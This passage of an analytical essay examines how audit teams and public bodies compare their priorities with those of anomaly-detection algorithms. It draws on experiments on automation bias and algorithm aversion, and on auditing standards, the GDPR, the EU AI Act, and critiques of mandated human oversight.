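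*Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general model of deliberation. The model represents which issues each person considers relevant, which substitutions each would accept, and who influences whom. In the model, the group decides only after it has settled on an agenda.

The main case is an invented hiring committee with two members, Alan and Betty, and two candidates, John and Mary. John has better references, Mary is better at logic, and they are equally good at philosophy. Alan considers references and philosophy relevant, while Betty considers references and logic relevant. A candidate wins by being at least as good as the other on every relevant criterion and better on at least one.

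Conradie and colleagues model a discussion by having each member go through the other's criteria and name acceptable replacements for each. A replacement remains only if it is acceptable for every criterion on that list. The committee then pools the remaining replacements from both lists. Suppose each member would keep references and would replace the other's special interest with anything from their own list. Then references are the only criterion left, so John gets the job.

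Now suppose that each member accepts the other's special interest and would also let it replace references. When Alan goes through Betty's list, he accepts only logic for both of her criteria, and when Betty goes through Alan's, she accepts only philosophy for both of his. The committee compares the candidates on philosophy and logic, and hires Mary.

| How the committee settles its agenda | Criteria | Result |
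|---|---|---|
| Keep what both consider relevant | References | John |
| Pool everything | References, philosophy, logic | No decision |
| Each defends their own criteria | References | John |
| Each gives way to the other's special interest | Philosophy, logic | Mary |

The model therefore predicts that the members' willingness to compromise can change who gets the job, even if they agree on all the facts about the candidates. Conradie and colleagues do not say which outcome is right. In another example, a couple choose between two cars by counting the relevant features on which each does well. If they count only the feature they both care about, one car wins, but if they pool all five features, the other wins. Both cases are hypothetical, so they show what the model implies but don't test how real groups behave.

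Pooling all the criteria leads to deadlock in the hiring case because the committee can hire only one person. It works better in an audit, where the team can check entries for several reasons at once and the only drawback is the extra time.

Giving up a shared priority is also riskier in an audit. Suppose an auditor has the agenda {tax, revenue} and an algorithm has {tax, inventory}. A compromise like the one that gets Mary hired would drop tax and leave {revenue, inventory}. Both sides singled out a4 because of its tax share, but under the new agenda it falls in a group of nine accounts. A team that allows substitutions should protect any account that both sides singled out.

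An algorithm also has no preferences about which features to give up, so somebody has to choose its substitutions, and that person could easily decide the outcome. People can manipulate the simpler rules too. Under the common agenda, an auditor can keep an account off the merged list by leaving it off their own, and under the distributed agenda, anyone can add an account by naming it. Conradie and colleagues leave this manipulation to future work. A team can reduce the problem by recording everyone's agenda before it announces how it will merge them.

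### How auditors respond when AI disagrees

All these methods assume that people will consider a disagreement on its merits. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which auditors evaluated a company's complex estimates, which are figures that managers have to judge because they can't look up an exact amount. The auditors received evidence that contradicted the managers. Some were told that it came from a human specialist, and others that it came from their firm's AI system.

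Auditors who thought the evidence came from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to the managers' figures. For instance, if managers expected to lose 10 million euros on bad loans and the evidence suggested 14 million, these auditors would stay closer to 10 million. The effect was strongest when the managers had used relatively objective inputs. This is worrying because an algorithm probably needs human judgement least when the inputs are objective.

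*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, especially when they aren't thinking carefully about its content. In a newer study by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, reported by Gies College of Business (2025), auditors' reliance on an algorithm's estimates depended partly on how the firm described the system's ability to adapt.

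Professionals' reluctance to rely on algorithms depends heavily on context, according to *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) contrasts experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, with experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019), in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people are.

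Auditors are experts who often see an algorithm make mistakes, since most of a detector's flags may be false alarms. They will probably become more sceptical of the detector the longer they use it. Some scepticism is justified, but it could also lead them to dismiss the occasional flag that matters.

### When reviewers defer

The opposite problem appears in an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

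| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A second reviewer who sees the algorithm's suggestion first may therefore add little protection against its errors. If the reviewer agrees with the algorithm, the team may wrongly treat that agreement as independent confirmation.

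Combining people and AI doesn't reliably give better decisions either. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Auditors with a detector may find more errors than auditors without one but fewer than they would by following the detector's own ranking, so an audit team should make both comparisons.

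### Showing reasons, and showing priorities

Giving people the algorithm's reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which people classified product reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

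An audit firm that tests explanations should therefore count correct and incorrect flags separately. On a hypothetical list of 20 real errors and 80 false alarms, auditors without explanations pursue 12 errors (60 per cent) and 24 false alarms (30 per cent). With explanations, they pursue 16 errors (80 per cent) and 40 false alarms (50 per cent). They find four more errors only because they follow the algorithm more often, and they are no better at telling correct flags from incorrect ones.

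Asking people to think before they see the answer seems to help more. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people make decisions about nutrition with AI support. Participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it than when they were shown the advice with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, so an audit firm that introduces such a step should expect complaints.

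These experiments showed people a verdict, an estimate or the reasons for one, but never their own priorities beside the algorithm's. We therefore can't infer from the results whether seeing that comparison would make auditors more discerning or merely more compliant. Either is plausible. An auditor who sees "inventory: you 0, algorithm 0.3" might remember a good reason for ignoring inventory, or might assume that the algorithm has detected something.

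A firm could test whether comparing agendas helps auditors with a fairly simple experiment. Auditors would first record their agendas and judge a set of entries, some with known errors. One group would then see only the algorithm's flags, another the flags with reasons, and a third the flags with a comparison of agendas. All of them would judge the entries again. The comparison would be useful if the third group corrected more of its mistakes than the others without changing more of its correct judgements.

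Such an experiment could also test whether auditors respond to the content of a disagreement or to its source. An algorithm's agenda has the same form as a colleague's, so the researchers could show one group of auditors both agendas without labels and ask which accounts they would now add to their own. Another group would see the same agendas with the sources named. If auditors added inventory when the source was hidden but rejected it when they knew the algorithm had suggested it, the firm would have evidence that it needs to change how it presents the algorithm's priorities.

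## Whether the comparison satisfies the demand for human oversight

Boersma and colleagues consider human supervision of algorithms necessary in auditing, but do not list the rules that require it. Which rules apply depends on what the algorithm is for. In a financial audit, professional standards make one person responsible for the opinion, whatever software the team used. When a public body uses an algorithm to select people for checks, European data protection law applies, and the EU's AI Act will cover some of these systems from December 2027. None of these rules mentions comparing agendas. A comparison can provide some evidence that people are supervising an algorithm, but an organisation that did nothing else would not satisfy any of these rules.

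### Rules for financial audits

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the auditing standards that many countries use. Its standard on managing audit quality, ISA 220 (Revised), makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, ultimately responsible for that quality. Partners can assign work to others, but according to the text in AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021), they must be involved enough to judge whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. They are also responsible for the appropriate use of resources, including software. A partner therefore can't excuse missing a fraud because the detector ranked the entry low.

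Auditors also need enough appropriate evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that using technology does not change this objective. A high outlier degree shows only that an entry is unusual. The auditor still has to find the invoice or contract that shows whether the entry is correct.

Several of these standards are changing. A revised fraud standard, ISA 240, takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), so most audits of the 2026 calendar year will still follow the old one. The board has also proposed new versions of its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, partly because auditors and companies use more technology. It is accepting comments until 15 December 2026, according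 to IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, and IAASB's *Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for late 2027. A guide to overseeing AI tools during an audit should appear in April or May 2027, but IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* states that the series it belongs to will add no new requirements.

In the United States, the engagement partner is likewise responsible for the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has amended its standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and responses to risk (AS 2301) to cover technology-assisted analysis. The amendments are meant to reduce the risk that auditors who use such analysis will issue a report without enough evidence. They apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which includes calendar year 2026. Among other things, they cover controls over information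 technology and the reliability of electronic information from the company, according to the Federal Register (2024). When the board adopted them, its chair said that inspectors had found auditors breaking the rules on evaluating items their software had identified, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* reports. An inspector will therefore want to know how the tool chose the items and what the team did with them.

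The most detailed guidance on detectors, the UK Financial Reporting Council's *AI in audit* (2025), describes a fictional firm with a tool for finding unusual journal entries. The firm decides to show auditors which features contributed most to each flag, to help them choose suitable follow-up work. In one audit, the tool flags some entries because their values are rare for their description and time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct, so they check the entries with the same description that the tool did not flag. Those entries record genuine transactions but have the wrong description. Knowing why the tool flagged some entries therefore leads the auditors to errors in entries it did not flag.

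Like the Dutch regulator's building blocks, this guidance does not add to the auditing standards.

### Rules for decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, so the current text may differ.

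An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a person sign off on the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had found that Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

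In 2020 the District Court of The Hague also ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to identify people at higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. It left open whether the resulting risk reports were automated decisions under the GDPR.

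People can also ask for an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian whom a phone company had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person must be able to understand which personal data the system used and how. An explanation may be enough if it shows how different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula is not.

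Article 14 of the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. Their designers must make it possible for the people overseeing them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). For the uses listed in the act's Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

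Software for financial audits is normally not high-risk, but some closely related uses are:

| Use of the system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unusual entries in a financial audit | Normally no | Annex III does not list financial audits |
| Rating the employees who post the entries | Yes | Annex III lists monitoring and evaluating workers |
| Assessing whether people qualify for public benefits | Yes | Annex III lists it |
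| Selecting taxpayers for administrative checks | Normally no | Annex III does not list it, and the act's recitals distinguish it from law enforcement |

Whether a detector is high-risk depends more on its intended purpose than on its technique. Using the name of the person who posted an entry does not by itself make a detector high-risk, but the stricter rules would apply if the audited company used the same detector to rate its bookkeepers.

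It is less clear whether choosing benefit recipients for investigation counts as assessing whether they qualify. It probably does if the investigation can end with the loss of the benefit. The act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as Rotterdam's ranking did.

### Understanding the system

Audit software normally falls outside Article 14, but an auditor needs most of the abilities the article describes to supervise it. The comparison most directly helps the auditor understand the software. Boersma and colleagues argue that their learned weights explain the detector as a whole, and that anyone can trace an entry's score back to its scores under each set.

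For other detectors, a team would have to rely on an approximate agenda, such as one learned by copying the detector's flags. This could be acceptable in principle, since the FRC allows explanations that describe how inputs affect outputs without describing the model's inner workings. It could also help smaller firms, which buy more of their tools from outside suppliers, because copying a detector requires only its inputs and outputs. According to the IAASB, suppliers usually limit what they reveal about a tool's design, and smaller firms hesitate to buy such tools because they fear scrutiny from regulators.

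An agenda shows which features a detector uses but doesn't show which errors it will miss. Suppose a company wrongly posts the same kind of private expense to other expenses 50 times. If γ is 0.05 and each posting counts separately, a group of 50 gives each entry an outlier degree of only 0.007. The detector would miss them all even if both it and the auditor gave all their weight to that account. The firm in the FRC's example deals with this weakness by also running fixed rules that look for account combinations its specialists consider unusual.

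The supervisor therefore also needs to know how often the detector misses each kind of error, which requires checking entries against documents.

### Noticing over-reliance

IFAC's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* describes automation bias as a tendency to favour a system's output even when there are reasons to doubt it. A dated agenda helps to detect this bias because it records what the auditor's priorities were before the auditor saw the algorithm's results.

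A firm that records its auditors' agendas every year can see whether they are moving towards the algorithm's. In the earlier example, the distance between the auditor and Algorithm B was 0.59. If the auditor's weights moved halfway towards Algorithm B's, the distance would fall to 0.30. This might mean that the auditor had learned something useful or had begun to defer to the algorithm. To tell the difference, the firm can mix entries with known answers into the work and count how often the auditor accepts a wrong result.

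The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers tools such as language models, suggests that reviewers may need to form an independent view and compare it with the tool's output. For example, an auditor could identify the main risks at a client before reading the tool's list. An agenda is an independent view of priorities but not of any particular entry, so an auditor could keep the same agenda for ten years and still accept every flag without thinking.

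### Overriding the result

A comparison can give a supervisor a reason to override an algorithm, but not the authority or the time to do it. A caseworker might see that a model weights an irrelevant feature heavily and still have to follow its ranking because a manager measures how many cases the caseworker closes. The organisation has to give the caseworker the authority to override the ranking, and should record how often the caseworker does so.

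An auditor can override the detector by dismissing a flag or by examining an entry it did not flag. The comparison helps more with the second, because it shows which accounts the detector ignores. Dismissing a flag requires evidence about the entry itself, and the firm in the FRC's example requires its auditors to follow up on every entry above the threshold.

The comparison does little for a person who wants to challenge a decision. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to know what mattered in their own case, but the weights describe the model as a whole. Changing one detail of the case, such as moving a7's inventory credit to revenue, and running the model again comes closer to the explanation the Court of Justice described.

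### What a comparison file should contain

The comparison probably contributes most to record-keeping, because it produces written priorities that other people can check. Under ISA 230, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what the team did, what it found, and how it reached its significant conclusions. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and an annual comparison cannot replace those logs.

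No standard prescribes a comparison file, but one that met the ISA 230 test would need roughly this:

| Part | What to record | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Purpose, version, settings and threshold for a flag | The firm approved this version for this purpose |
| Data | Source, period, features, intervals and tests of completeness | The totals match the ledger |
| Experts' agendas | Each person's weights, how the team obtained them, and the date | The experts had not yet seen the results |
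| Algorithm's agenda | Candidate sets, weights with their signs, and variation between training runs | A new run gives similar weights |
| Differences | Distance, conflict, entries flagged by only one side, and distances between experts | Recalculating gives the same numbers |
| Outcomes | Errors found in the disputed entries and in a random sample of unflagged ones | The documents support the findings |
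| Decisions | Changes accepted or rejected, with reasons and the name of whoever decided | The team carried out the changes |
| Next comparison | Events that would require a new one, such as a software update | No such event has happened since |

If the algorithm's agenda is a copy, the file should also include how many of the detector's flags the copy reproduces. If the system selects people, the file should include the false alarm rate for each group.

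The FRC advises firms to keep general information about a tool in one central place instead of in every client's file, including how they developed and tested it and what training they offer. The audit file then needs the version, any special settings, the data the team entered, and how the team used the results. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can document centrally. The FRC also warns that too much documentation can take time away from work that would improve the audit more.

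A short record can be enough if it is specific. For example, the auditors might write, "Inventory: auditors 0, 0 and 0.1; algorithm 0.3. We examined 60 entries that only the algorithm had flagged and found 3 errors, all in inventory. We added inventory to our agenda on 14 January." An inspector can check every part of this, but could not tell from "Differences reviewed, no concerns" how much work the auditors had done, if any.

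### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green makes the strongest objection to rules like these in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. The experiments on mammograms and on explanations give some support to this claim. Green also argues that the policies can do harm, because having a human in the process makes a flawed system seem acceptable. A city might refuse to let an unreliable model decide who loses a benefit but accept the same model if a caseworker reviews its results. If the caseworker nearly always agrees with the model, the decisions hardly change, but the caseworker can now be blamed for them.

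Defenders of the comparison can reply that it gives the supervisor something definite to check. A caseworker who sees one case at a time may never notice that a model treats a poor command of Dutch as a warning sign. A supervisor who compares the model's weights with the priorities of experienced caseworkers can notice this quickly and ask for a justification before the city uses the model.

The Dutch welfare systems support this reply only in part. A list of the main features in Rotterdam's model, such as fluency in Dutch, would have raised the right question. But someone at the city had chosen to include those features, and caseworkers may also have considered them relevant. If so, the comparison would have shown close agreement, and the city could have cited it as proof that the model reflected professional judgement. This would have made a discriminatory system look more legitimate, as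 Green fears.

In Amsterdam, the comparison would probably have helped even less, because finding the bias that remained in Smart Check required counting whom the model flagged. A list of 15 reasonable features with reasonable weights might have falsely reassured a supervisor.

An organisation can also bias the result in its favour by choosing experts who already agree with the algorithm, or by including only the experts' own feature sets among the candidates. Recording these choices before the comparison makes such manipulation harder, but only if an inspector checks that the records predate it.

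The reply therefore holds for faults that are visible in the features and that the experts do not share. For other faults, the comparison needs the outcome checks in the file. An organisation that omits those checks should not present the comparison as evidence of oversight.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could review the plan before the agency went ahead. A comparison of agendas fits this proposal better than it fits routine review of individual cases, because it describes the whole system and can be ready before anyone's benefit is at stake.

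Researchers could test whether the comparison helps with such decisions by giving supervisors ten reliable detectors and ten with hidden faults, and asking which ones they would approve. Half the supervisors would get an ordinary description of each detector, and the other half would also get a comparison with experts' agendas. If the comparison reduced approvals of faulty detectors from eight to four without reducing approvals of reliable ones, the result would support the reply to Green. If approvals of faulty detectors rose to nine, he would be right about this form of oversight too. Some of the faults should be ones that the experts share, since the comparison is most likely to give false reassurance about those.
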